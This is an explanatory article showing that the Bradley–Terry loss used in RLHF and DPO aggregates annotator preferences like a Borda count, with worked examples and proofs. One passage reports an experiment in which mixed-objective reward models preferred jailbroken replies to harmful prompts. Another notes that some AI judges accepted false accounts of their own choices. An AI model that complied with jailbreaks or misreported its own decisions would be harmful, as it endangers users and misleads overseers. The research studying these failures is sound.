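# The voting rules implied by preference loss functions

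## What does it mean to call a preference loss a voting rule?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training in which annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and an optimiser adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. The optimiser minimises a preference loss, which penalises the model for scoring a rejected response above the preferred one. When two annotators disagree about a pair, no set of scores can satisfy both, and the loss determines whose preference prevails in the single model that results. Social choice theory, the branch of economics and mathematics that studies voting, deals with the same problem of turning many rankings into one result. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) concludes that fine-tuning on human preferences is a form of voting, with the loss function as the rule.

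### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It can then continue text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, so developers add further training stages, known together as post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorts these into instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference fine-tuning, which improves tone, style and other qualities that people can recognise more easily than specify; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Most recent innovation has been in the last of these, but it cannot be used for the many requests that have no checkable answer.

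*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a recipe that later work treats as standard. The researchers hired about 40 contractors as annotators. For each of about 33,000 prompts, an annotator ranked four to nine responses, and a ranking of K responses supplied K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons. The researchers then used those comparisons to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to push the language model (the "policy") towards responses with high reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

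The loss for the reward model comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose each response i has a hidden strength p(i) > 0, and an annotator prefers i to j with probability p(i) / (p(i) + p(j)). Write each strength as e^r(i), so that the score r can be any number, and divide top and bottom by e^r(i). The probability becomes σ(r(i) − r(j)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between two scores matters. Choosing the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable is the same as minimising the average of

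−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

The Bradley–Terry loss for a comparison is 0.69 if the model scores both responses equally, 0.13 if it scores the preferred response two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred response two points lower.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) removed the separate reward model. The reinforcement learning step maximises reward minus β times a measure of drift from the starting model. This problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β·log(new probability / starting probability), plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The loss uses only differences between rewards, so the shared term cancels. The result is the Bradley–Terry loss with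 the policy's log-ratios, scaled by β, in place of the rewards. The question of whose preferences prevail is therefore the same whether or not a developer trains a reward model.

### Candidates, ballots and a result

Responses are the candidates, annotators are the voters, the dataset is the stack of ballots, and the scores that minimise the loss are the election result. A written principle or an AI judge can also serve as an annotator. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes a social choice function, which picks one winner, from a social welfare function, which returns a full ranking. A reward model is closer to a social welfare function, since sorting responses by reward gives a ranking.

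Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, write the correspondence as a formula. Let n(a≻b) be the number of annotators who prefer a to b. The total loss is the sum, over all ordered pairs, of

n(a≻b) · ℓ(r(b) − r(a)),

and setting ℓ(x) = ln(1 + e^x) gives the Bradley–Terry loss. Other choices of ℓ give other losses, and potentially other voting rules.

An example makes this concrete. One hundred annotators each rank three responses to a prompt:

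| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | A | B | C |
| 10 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | A | C |
| 40 | B | C | A |

Each ranking contains three comparisons, for 300 in all. A beats B by 51 to 49, A beats C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 90 to 10. So A is the Condorcet winner, meaning the option that wins a head-to-head majority vote against each of the others. It is also the first choice of 51 annotators, but 40 put it last, while only 10 put B last.

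If the dataset held only the comparisons of A with B, the loss would be smallest where σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.51, which puts A ahead by 0.04. With two candidates, then, the loss simply follows the majority. With three it cannot match every tally. The 90–10 split between B and C calls for a gap of 2.20. Add the 0.04 and A should lead C by 2.24, which corresponds to about 90 annotators in 100 preferring A to C. Only 60 do, and their tally calls for a gap of 0.41. No three numbers fit all three tallies, so the minimiser has to compromise, and *how* it compromises is the voting rule. (With every pair weighted equally, it ranks responses by the Borda count, defined below.)

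The formula uses only the pairwise tallies, so it loses any other information in the annotators' ballots. Suppose the ballots had instead been 41 for A, B, C; 19 for B, A, C; 30 for B, C, A; and 10 for C, A, B. Every pairwise tally would be the same as before, but B would now be the first choice of 49 annotators and A of only 41. For any given scores, a loss of this form takes the same value on both sets of ballots, so it must return the same result for both. It therefore cannot implement the rule that the option with the most first choices wins.

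### Rules and properties

The Borda count ranks options by their average share of wins over all other options. C wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 10% of those with B, for an average of 25%. The Copeland rule ranks options by how many others they beat by majority, regardless of the size of each majority, so A scores two, B one and C zero. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise votes. In the example it puts all its weight on A, but it would spread its weight over all three options if majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to standard RLHF, leads to exactly this rule.

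Social choice theorists compare such rules by the properties, or axioms, that they satisfy.

| Property | Requirement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority consistency | Whenever the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking, the rule returns that ranking | The majorities give A over B over C, so the rule must return that order |
| Pareto optimality | If every voter prefers a to b, the result ranks a above b | B leads C by 90 to 10; if the other ten came round, B would have to finish above C |
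| Anonymity | The result does not change when two voters exchange their opinions | An annotator who ranks A first swaps ballots with one who ranks B first, and nothing happens |
| Reinforcement | If two separate electorates reach the same result, the merged electorate reaches it too | Two teams of 50 both arrive at A over B over C; the full 100 must as well |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of two options depends only on how voters compare those two | The 40 who rank B, C, A switch to B, A, C; nobody has changed sides on A against B, so those two keep their order |
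| Clone independence | Adding near-copies of an option does not change how the other options fare | A paraphrase of C joins the list, next to C on every ballot; A and B stay as they were |

No voting rule has every property one might want. Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more options, a rule that turns any set of rankings into one ranking and satisfies Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives must copy one fixed voter's ranking. According to Stanford, the Borda count avoids this by giving up independence. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, warn against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that collective input is hopeless. The properties worth having depend on the decision being made.

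### Where an election and a dataset differ

Dai and Fleisig also give the most careful account of where the analogy between RLHF and voting is weak. In a textbook election the candidates are few and fixed, and each voter ranks all of them. In RLHF the candidates are all possible responses to all possible prompts. Annotators see only a sample of these, and each annotator compares a small subset of the sample, with no guarantee about who judges what. The annotators may also not represent the wider population. RLHF has a different purpose too, because a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, while an election only has to pick a winner from the candidates who stood.

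Incomplete ballots are the easiest of these to accommodate. If a random annotator judges a random pair each time, then over a large dataset the comparisons of A with B still split 51 to 49, and the loss has the same minimiser as with complete ballots. The 100 rankings can represent a population that the dataset samples. Real datasets are rarely sampled this way, and the election can be hard to identify in the data. Wu (2026) points out in *Aligning to Illusions* that the usual pipeline treats one annotation per pair as sufficient. A prompt may then have only one voter, and disagreement appears only between prompts similar enough for the reward model to score them alike.

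A deeper problem is that the supply of candidate responses is unlimited. Dai and Fleisig divide the task into aggregating preferences over the responses people saw and generalising to those they did not, and observe that RLHF research has worked almost entirely on generalising. Classical properties cover only aggregation. A theorem about responses A, B and C does not directly apply to response D to a new prompt, and some properties fail when the reward model cannot produce every ranking. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, therefore call impossibility results such as Arrow's "suggestive but not directly dispositive" in this setting.

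Dai and Fleisig try to restate the properties for scores. Their version of unanimity requires that, for any two responses, seen or unseen, if everyone in the population prefers one to the other by more than some margin, the reward model must separate them by more than that margin. This seems a fair translation of Pareto optimality. Their version of Condorcet consistency is less convincing, because it averages the strength of preference across the population. If 51 people mildly prefer A and 49 strongly prefer B, the average favours B even though the majority prefers A, so the new property can require the opposite of the old one. They set aside other properties, such as the requirement that a rule never ends in a tie, as having no clear counterpart.

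### Voters or measuring instruments?

The Bradley–Terry model explains disagreement without reference to voting. It assumes that each response has one true strength, which annotators report with random error. Under this assumption, a 51–49 split between A and B means that they are about equally good, not that 49 people lost. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the long tradition behind this view but reject it for alignment, where people "can have legitimate differences of opinion".

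The running example shows how data could distinguish the two readings. If all 100 annotators were measuring the same three strengths with Bradley–Terry error, the first two tallies would predict about 90 votes for A over C, give or take a few. The count is 60, which indicates that the annotators form camps rather than sharing one scale with noise. The agreement rates that developers usually report are much less informative. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61% for two random annotators in the example. A rate of 73% could come from like-minded people making mistakes or from stable factions.

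Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the answer depends on why the developer asked annotators. They may serve as an *extension* of the developer, applying its judgement to cases it has no time for. They may supply *evidence*, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may hold *authority*, as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind because its members represent the public. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when hiring annotators. Coyne classes Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant as evidence because the company let crowdworkers interpret those words and did not filter the workers by agreement. Authority requires a random or representative panel and a developer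 willing to defer to it, and Coyne's clearest examples are research proposals.

So the best-known pipelines were not designed as elections. Their loss can still be described as a voting rule, because its minimiser turns tallies into a ranking whatever the annotators' role. But that role affects whether violating a property counts as a fault. Anonymity is a requirement of fairness between voters, and it is a poor one when annotators provide evidence about facts, since an annotator with medical training should count for more on a medical prompt. Even Pareto optimality is less compelling under extension, where Coyne sees no reason why developers shouldn't overrule annotators they think are mistaken. Clone independence remains the easiest to justify, because five extra paraphrases of C are no reason to reorder A and B, whether their scores count votes or estimate quality.

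Both readings assume that labels reflect what annotators think, and two studies from 2026 question that. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated from 1 to 100, one annotator gave an identical exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 16.7% of repeat judgements on prompts with equivalent meaning differed by more than 30 points. The more inconsistent half of those annotators rated content 13 points less harmful on average than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

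These figures need some care because the PluriHarms result rests on three pairs of equivalent prompts, and it uses ratings on a scale, where a person's ratings can vary by 30 points without changing how they order two responses. It is also an open question, as Ghafouri and colleagues say, whether filtering produces a better reward model. But the tilt towards leniency is a problem for anyone hoping that errors will average out. If annotators are voters, the tilt also makes filtering a political choice, because filtering removes more people from one side.

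Wu ran a different test, in which fifty people chose between pairs of responses. On four trials each, the next page showed them the response they had *rejected* and asked them to justify having picked it. They did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps. Because the swap came after the choice, when the alternative was no longer on screen, this is better evidence that people hold such judgements loosely than that their original choices were meaningless. Some of the justifications fitted the response the person had really chosen. AI judges are not a safe substitute, because four of the fifteen models Wu tested became significantly more likely to accept a false account of their own choice when Wu removed their earlier reasoning from view.

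Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers should establish whether labels are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. How much careless labels damage a voting property depends on the margin. Pareto optimality applies only when every voter prefers a to b, so a few careless labels are enough to stop it from ever applying. Majority-based properties are fragile when the vote is close. In the example, A is the Condorcet winner by two votes. Reversing each label with a probability of one in ten puts B ahead of A about one time in three, but does not threaten B's lead over C.

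## Which voting rule does the standard loss apply?

In the running example, 51 of the 100 annotators rank response A first, so A beats both of its rivals by majority. Yet a reward model that minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on all 300 comparisons gives its highest score to B. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved more generally, in *Distributional Preference Learning*, that a model that minimises this loss ranks responses by Borda count if annotators compare every pair of responses equally often and the model can give each response any score.

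### Setting the gradient to zero

Write p(a,b) for the share of annotators who prefer a to b, so that p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1. The average Bradley–Terry loss on this pair is

−p(a,b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(b,a) · log σ(r(b) − r(a)),

and the total loss adds up this expression over all pairs with equal weight. At the minimum, the slope of the total with respect to every score is zero. The slope of −log σ(x) is σ(x) − 1, and σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), so raising r(a) changes the loss on the pair at the rate

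p(a,b) · (σ(r(a) − r(b)) − 1) + p(b,a) · σ(r(a) − r(b)).

Because the two shares add to one, this collapses to σ(r(a) − r(b)) − p(a,b), which is the share of wins over b that the model predicts for a, minus the share that a really has. Adding these up over all rivals b and setting the sum to zero gives

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a,b).

The right-hand side is a's Borda count, as a total instead of an average. The loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so scores that satisfy this equation for every response minimize the loss.

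The last step is to show that the scores follow Borda order. Adding ½, which is σ(0), to both sides includes a's comparison with itself in the left-hand sum. That sum is then S(r(a)), where S(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all responses c. S is the same function for every response and increases with t, so one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

If a response wins every comparison, no finite score satisfies the equation, because σ never reaches 1, so the optimiser can keep raising the score indefinitely. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle this by adding a small penalty on the square of each score. The penalty adds another increasing term to the left-hand side, so the order is still the Borda order.

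In the example, B wins 49 comparisons with A and 90 with C, for 139. A wins 51 + 60 = 111, and C wins 40 + 10 = 50. Solving the equations puts B ahead of A by 0.41 and A ahead of C by 0.90, with these predictions:

| Comparison | Annotators out of 100 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 49 | 60 |
| A over C | 60 | 71 |
| B over C | 90 | 79 |

Every prediction is wrong by 11 votes. B's predicted support is too high against A and too low against C, but the errors cancel, so B's total is still exactly 139. The equations constrain only these totals, so a 51–49 majority for A can become a predicted 60–40 majority for B.

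*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to the fine-tuned policy. The higher a response's Borda score, the more an ideal optimiser raises its probability relative to the starting model. The size of the change depends on the drift penalty β. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of B over A by about 60. If the starting model produced the two equally often, the fine-tuned model would choose B over A about 98% of the time, although slightly more annotators prefer A.

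Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Those papers assumed that the data came from a Bradley–Terry model. In *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) came closer to the modern result by asking when various algorithms recover the best ranking from random comparisons. They were surprised to find that fitting a Bradley–Terry model succeeds under the same "low-noise" condition as the Borda count, and this condition is weaker than the Bradley–Terry assumption. The running example violates the low-noise condition, which in essence requires that whenever a majority prefers a to b, a also has the higher Borda count.

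Siththaranjan and colleagues' own contribution was to ask how the loss handles disagreement that the reward model's inputs can't explain. They call the cause *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions the annotator followed, and lapses of attention. The theorem covers all of them because only the final shares p(a,b) enter the loss.

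### Which properties hold

| Property | Borda count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Holds | If everyone prefers a to b, then anyone who prefers b to some c also prefers a to c. So a does at least as well as b against every c, and wins all their direct comparisons |
| Anonymity | Holds | Swapping two annotators' ballots leaves every tally unchanged |
| Majority (an option that more than half rank first must win) | Fails | 51 rank A first, and B wins |
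| Condorcet consistency (a Condorcet winner must win) | Fails | A beats B and C head to head, and B wins |
| Pairwise majority consistency | Fails | The majorities give A, B, C, but the scores give B, A, C |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Fails | Delete C, and A beats B by 51 to 49 |
| Clone independence | Fails | Start with only A and B, then add a paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below it. B now beats A by 149 to 102 |

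Reinforcement also holds, since the totals of two electorates simply add.

The failure of independence is the easiest to overlook in practice. In the example, adding C to the dataset changes which of A and B the model learns to produce, even though C finishes last and nobody changes their mind about A and B.

Borda can override a large majority. Suppose a share m of annotators rank A first and B second, and the rest rank B first and A last. With K responses on the list, B wins whenever m is below (K − 1)/K. This threshold is two-thirds with three responses and 89% with nine, the most that InstructGPT's annotators ranked for one prompt. Such extreme profiles are probably rare, but longer lists allow Borda to override larger majorities.

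Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) showed in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that models of this kind do not always follow the majority. This is compatible with a later result by Xiao and colleagues, cited in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), that RLHF satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency if a single annotator labels each pair. With one label per pair, the "majority" on that pair is one person, and if those labels form a ranking, ordering the options by number of wins reproduces it. But a random annotator asked about A and B would choose B 49% of the time, so consistency with single labels gives little assurance of consistency with the majority of all 100 annotators.

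Cycles cause a different problem. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) considers three annotators whose rankings form a cycle, so that each option beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other. All three options have the same Borda count, so in theory their rewards tie. But randomness in training will leave one slightly ahead, and reinforcement learning may then concentrate on that option even though the annotators' rankings give no reason to favor it.

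### Why strong preferences count for less

Borda totals also have an interpretation in terms of how much each annotator values each response. Let u(a,z) be the utility, or value, that annotator z gets from response a. Let F_z(x) be the share of candidate responses that z values below x, counting ties as half. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that

Borda count of a = average over annotators z of F_z(u(a,z)).

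Average utility averages u(a,z) directly, whereas Borda first converts each utility into a percentile on that annotator's own scale. So an annotator who values three responses at 0, 1 and 2 has the same influence as one who values them at 0, 1 and 100. If each annotator's utilities follow roughly a bell curve, F_z is S-shaped and flat at both ends, so a superb response scores barely higher than a very good one, and a disastrous response barely lower than a poor one.

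Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical assistant for college applicants. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would prefer other content, so the reward model learns to favour responses that omit it. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users lose one unit of utility from an irrelevant paragraph about the grant, and the other 20% gain 50 units by learning how to pay for college. Including the paragraph raises average utility by 9.2 units, but only a fifth of the comparisons favour it.

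This problem comes from using comparisons without knowing the user's income, not from the Borda count in particular. With two options, Borda and majority rule coincide, so a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner would also leave out the grant. If the prompt mentioned income, the reward model could learn a separate preference for each group.

A second example, similar to the running one, does separate Borda from majority rule. Sixty per cent of people value a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Ninety per cent value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1. Everyone values c at 2. Option a has the highest average utility, 6 against 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and it wins both majority votes by 60 to 40. But b beats c by 90 to 10, so for every 100 people b gets 130 wins, 90 against c and 40 against a, while a gets 120. The loss therefore ranks b first, even though both the majority and average utility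 favour a.

The Borda count performs well when annotators are all judging the same thing and differ only through random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to each response's utility, then under mild conditions the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility. The two rankings can differ when the noise distribution varies between responses, for example when some responses divide people and others do not.

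### What comparisons cannot reveal

In general, no loss can recover average utility from the same data, as an example with two options shows. Suppose everyone values a at 0. In one world, half the annotators value b at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. In both worlds, exactly half the annotators prefer b. A learning algorithm receives identical data and returns the same scores, so it is wrong about the average in at least one of the worlds. More data of the same kind will not help. Regression on numerical ratings avoids the problem in principle, because ratings record the size of each preference.

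Halpern and colleagues show that even if people who care more choose more reliably, inconsistency in their choices is not enough to reveal intensity unless the probability of choosing a response rises linearly with the utility gap. Suppose each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities. If three-quarters of them gain 1 from response a and a quarter lose 4, a wins about 55% of comparisons, although it lowers average utility by 0.25. It would also win about 55% if everybody gained 0.21 from it.

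Comparisons can still help raise average utility. A rule's performance is usually measured by its *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the rule delivers. Halpern and colleagues report bounds due to Gölz and colleagues for annotators who choose according to Bradley–Terry, with utilities between 0 and 1. The bounds depend on η, which measures how sharply annotators' choices respond to a difference in utility. When η is large, the Borda winner's distortion is at least about η and at most of order η². No rule that uses one comparison per annotator can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which leads to maximal lotteries, achieves that bound, so Borda's distortion is at least about twice the lowest achievable.

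*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that the limitation can arise even when annotators agree. The paper treats a pretrained model as a collection of skills and post-training as learning which skill to apply to which prompt. A model cannot distinguish every prompt from every other, so it sometimes has to pick one skill for a group of prompts that would each do best with a different one. The prompts then act as voters. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, every algorithm has some objective on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable model by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of skills. This worst-case theorem doesn't predict the size of the shortfall on ordinary tasks.

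### Evidence from trained models

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem most directly in an artificial setting where each alternative is a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility is a. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin toss sets it to 2a on heads and zero on tails, so average utility is still a and rises smoothly through the threshold. The Borda count, however, drops from 0.90 to 0.45 there, because on tails the top alternatives lose to almost everything. The researchers' model learned scores that followed the Borda count closely and departed from average utility.

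Their better-known experiment used HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. In one part, annotators chose the more helpful reply to each conversation, and in the other, the more harmless one. The objective behind each label was meant to be the hidden context, but reward models could infer it from the prompt because the harmlessness part consisted mostly of prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. To hide it, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 labelled by the original objective instead, its labels agreed with the human ones 63% of the time.

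They then trained reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using helpfulness labels, harmlessness labels or both. They tested the models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. In each pair, one reply was safe and the other complied.

| Training labels | Preferred the jailbroken reply | Agreed with annotators on helpfulness |
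|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful reply in 47 of the 187 pairs, while the harmlessness model did so in 7. So mixing two objectives in one reward model, without indicating which objective each label served, can undo much of the protection that harmlessness labels provide. This is a good reason to record why an annotator chose a response.

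The experiment is weak evidence about the Borda count, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose Borda as the mechanism. Where the two objectives conflict, they argue, the direct vote is roughly tied, and a jailbroken reply can win because it is much more helpful than other replies. But the observed rate of 25% is close to 28%, the midpoint between the two single-objective rates, and many other ways of combining the labels would also give a rate between those two. HH-RLHF compares each reply with only one other, so nobody could count its wins over a full list. The experiment also did not train a chatbot on the reward models. The models date from 2023, and the rates do not indicate how easily anyone could jailbreak a current system.

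The same experiment tested *distributional preference learning*, a way to detect hidden context by training the reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range indicates that annotators' judgements depend on something missing from the model's input. In one version, the responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two combined. Judging each response by the bottom of its range, so that one objective could nearly veto it, cut the jailbreak rate to 13.4% in the best version, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. Detecting disagreement was not enough to produce this improvement, since without the cautious scoring the same version had a jailbreak rate of 32.1%, worse than the standard model's.

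Maura-Rivero and colleagues later came somewhat closer to testing the rule itself by comparing standard RLHF with training towards a maximal lottery in controlled experiments. The lottery-based method followed the majority more closely and was less sensitive to irrelevant options, as one would expect if standard RLHF behaves like Borda.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) compared Bradley–Terry fitting with plain win counts on the same simulated tournaments of 50 items and found nearly identical accuracy. The theorem predicts this when every pair of items is compared equally often. A third ranking method was just as accurate, and the quality of the comparisons mattered far more than the method. But the study measured accuracy against a correct ranking, and the choice of voting rule matters most when no correct ranking exists and annotators split into groups with different preferences.

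### Is Borda a bad rule?

An and Du observe that preference-learning objectives apply the Borda count even when their designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. Developers did not adopt the rule on its merits, but it may still be a reasonable choice.

The main argument for Borda is that it rewards broad acceptability. Halpern and colleagues describe the typical Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. In the example, 90 annotators rank B first or second, while 40 rank A last. If one model has to serve all 100 people, a response that nearly everyone finds tolerable may well be better than one that a bare majority likes and a large minority ranks last. Borda also cannot elect an option that loses every head-to-head vote, because such an option wins less than half of its comparisons and some other option must win more.

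Borda is also less fragile in close contests. Reversing one label in ten at random often flips the majority between A and B, but B loses its Borda lead in only about one case in a thousand. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, apart from rescaling the points, Borda is the only points-by-rank rule that can be computed from pairwise tallies, so a developer who wants to award points by rank but has only pairwise data has no alternative.

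The usual objection is that compromise produces bland responses. Halpern and colleagues note that a moderately acceptable response can beat a distinctive one that some people love and others hate. This seems a real drawback in creative writing, but many developers might want it for medical or political questions.

A more serious objection is that "broadly acceptable" always means acceptable relative to the other responses in the dataset. B wins because it beats C by so much, and C is there only because someone's sampling procedure produced it. Borda can also miss a good compromise. Zhao and colleagues give a case with three voters in which A is best for two and worst for the third, while C is everyone's second choice. A wins by four points to three. If C is almost as good as A for the first two voters and much better for the third, C has the higher total utility, but the rankings do not record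 how strongly each voter prefers one response to another.

### Why annotators gain by misreporting

Because comparisons with C help to decide between A and B, an annotator can affect which of the two ranks higher by lying about C. Suppose the 40 annotators who report B, C, A really think B, A, C. If they reported this honestly, A would win all 100 of its comparisons with C and finish with 151 wins, ahead of B with 139. By marking C as better than A, they take 40 wins from A without changing B's total, so B finishes ahead by 139 to 111. They can do this without changing their answers about A and B, and 13 of them lying would have been enough.

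A's supporters could retaliate, and A would win again if 29 of the 41 who rank B second marked C as better than B. If every supporter of A or B ranked the other side's favourite last, A would have 102 wins, C 100 and B 98. C would then be only two wins behind A, although 90 of the 100 annotators actually consider it the worst response.

Siththaranjan and colleagues cite Michael Dummett's 1998 work on the Borda count to show that the rule can reward misreporting. Their theorem implies that anyone whose labels train a reward model has the same incentive. The practical risk depends on who the annotators are. A contractor who sees isolated pairs and has no stake in the result lacks the knowledge and motive to misreport strategically, but an organised group of users rating a deployed chatbot might have both.

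Switching to another ordinary voting rule would not remove the incentive to lie. A theorem from the 1970s, due to Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, shows that voters can sometimes gain by lying under any rule without randomness in which at least three options can win and no single voter always decides the result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes two ways to limit the damage. One, from Kleine Buening and colleagues, fits a separate model to each annotator's labels and takes the median. This leaves annotators little to gain by lying, but it needs enough labels from each person to fit a model. The other is random dictatorship, which adopts the ranking of one annotator drawn by lot, so nobody can gain by lying. In the example, it would select A with probability 51% and B with probability 49%.

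## What changes when some pairs are compared more often than others?

The Borda result assumes that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often. Few preference datasets meet that condition, and when it fails, the winner depends on how often each pair is compared as well as on people's opinions. In the running example, A overtakes B once annotators compare A with B more than 15 times as often as they compare either with C, even if everyone's opinions stay the same.

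### The general condition

Let n(a,b) be the number of comparisons of a with b, and W(a) the number of comparisons that a wins. Setting the slope of the loss to zero as before, but with each pair counted as often as it occurs, gives

Σ_b n(a,b) · σ(r(a) − r(b)) = W(a).

The left-hand side is the number of wins the scores predict for a against the opponents it met. If every n(a,b) is the same, dividing by that count gives back the Borda equation. The proof that scores follow Borda order needed one increasing function S shared by all responses. With unequal counts, each response has its own mix of opponents and therefore its own function, so the proof no longer applies.

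When some pairs are compared more often than others, a response's raw win rate can't replace its Borda count. Suppose annotators compare A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times, but never A with C. B wins 139 of its 200 comparisons and A wins 51 of its 100, yet the loss scores A 0.04 higher than B. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that when a response has only one opponent, the gap between their scores exactly matches their head-to-head results, and A beat B by 51 to 49. B's 90 wins over C raise B's score, but they raise A's by the same amount.

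The equations have a unique solution, up to adding a constant to every score, if chains of comparisons connect all the responses and no group of responses wins all its comparisons with the rest. No chain connects responses to different prompts, so the tallies don't determine the difference between their scores.

### Fifteen to one

To find out when A overtakes B, hold their scores equal and see which way the data pull. Write n_AB for the number of comparisons of A with B, and n_C for the number of comparisons of each with C. A wins 60% of its comparisons with C and B wins 90%, so the best shared score predicts 75% for both. A's actual wins minus its predicted wins are then

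(0.51 − 0.50) · n_AB + (0.60 − 0.75) · n_C = 0.01 · n_AB − 0.15 · n_C.

If this is positive, moving A above B lowers the loss, and because the loss is convex, A is above B at its minimum. The sign changes at n_AB = 15 · n_C.

If annotators make x comparisons of A with C and y comparisons of B with C, the same calculation works with the harmonic mean of x and y, 2xy/(x + y), in place of n_C. The harmonic mean is small whenever either count is small, so collecting too few comparisons for just one of these pairs can have the same effect as oversampling A with B.

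| A with B | A with C | B with C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | B leads A by 0.41 |
| 1,500 | 100 | 100 | A and B tie |
| 3,000 | 100 | 100 | A leads B by 0.02 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | A leads B by 0.04 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | B leads A by 1.79 |

In the last row, the scores predict that 86 annotators in 100 prefer B to A, but only 49 do. C comes last in every row, and no schedule could put it first. The top-scoring response has a predicted win rate of at least one half, so by the general condition it must have won at least half of its comparisons, whereas C loses most of its comparisons with both A and B. Similarly, A can never finish last, because it wins most of its comparisons with both B and C.

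### Which properties survive

Noothigattu and colleagues' counterexample to pairwise majority consistency has three responses. Response a beats both b and c by 3 to 2, while b beats c by 10 to 1. The majorities give the order a, b, c, but minimizing the loss gives b a score 0.32 higher than a's. Each win over c raises b's score, which exceeds a's once b has more than four such wins.

This counterexample does not rely on the unequal counts of 5, 5 and 11, contrary to what Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) say in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. With equal counts and the same shares, b still wins, with a Borda total of 1.31 against 1.20 for a. Changing the counts could even correct the result, since a would win if there were 15 comparisons of a with b, split 9 to 6.

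Noothigattu and colleagues also drew shares uniformly at random from the cases where majorities rank three responses without a cycle. The Bradley–Terry ranking differed from the majority ranking in 16.6% of these draws. The Borda formula gives exactly one in six, so this is the failure rate when every pair is compared equally often. Real annotators' shares are not uniformly random, so the rate in practice could be much higher or lower.

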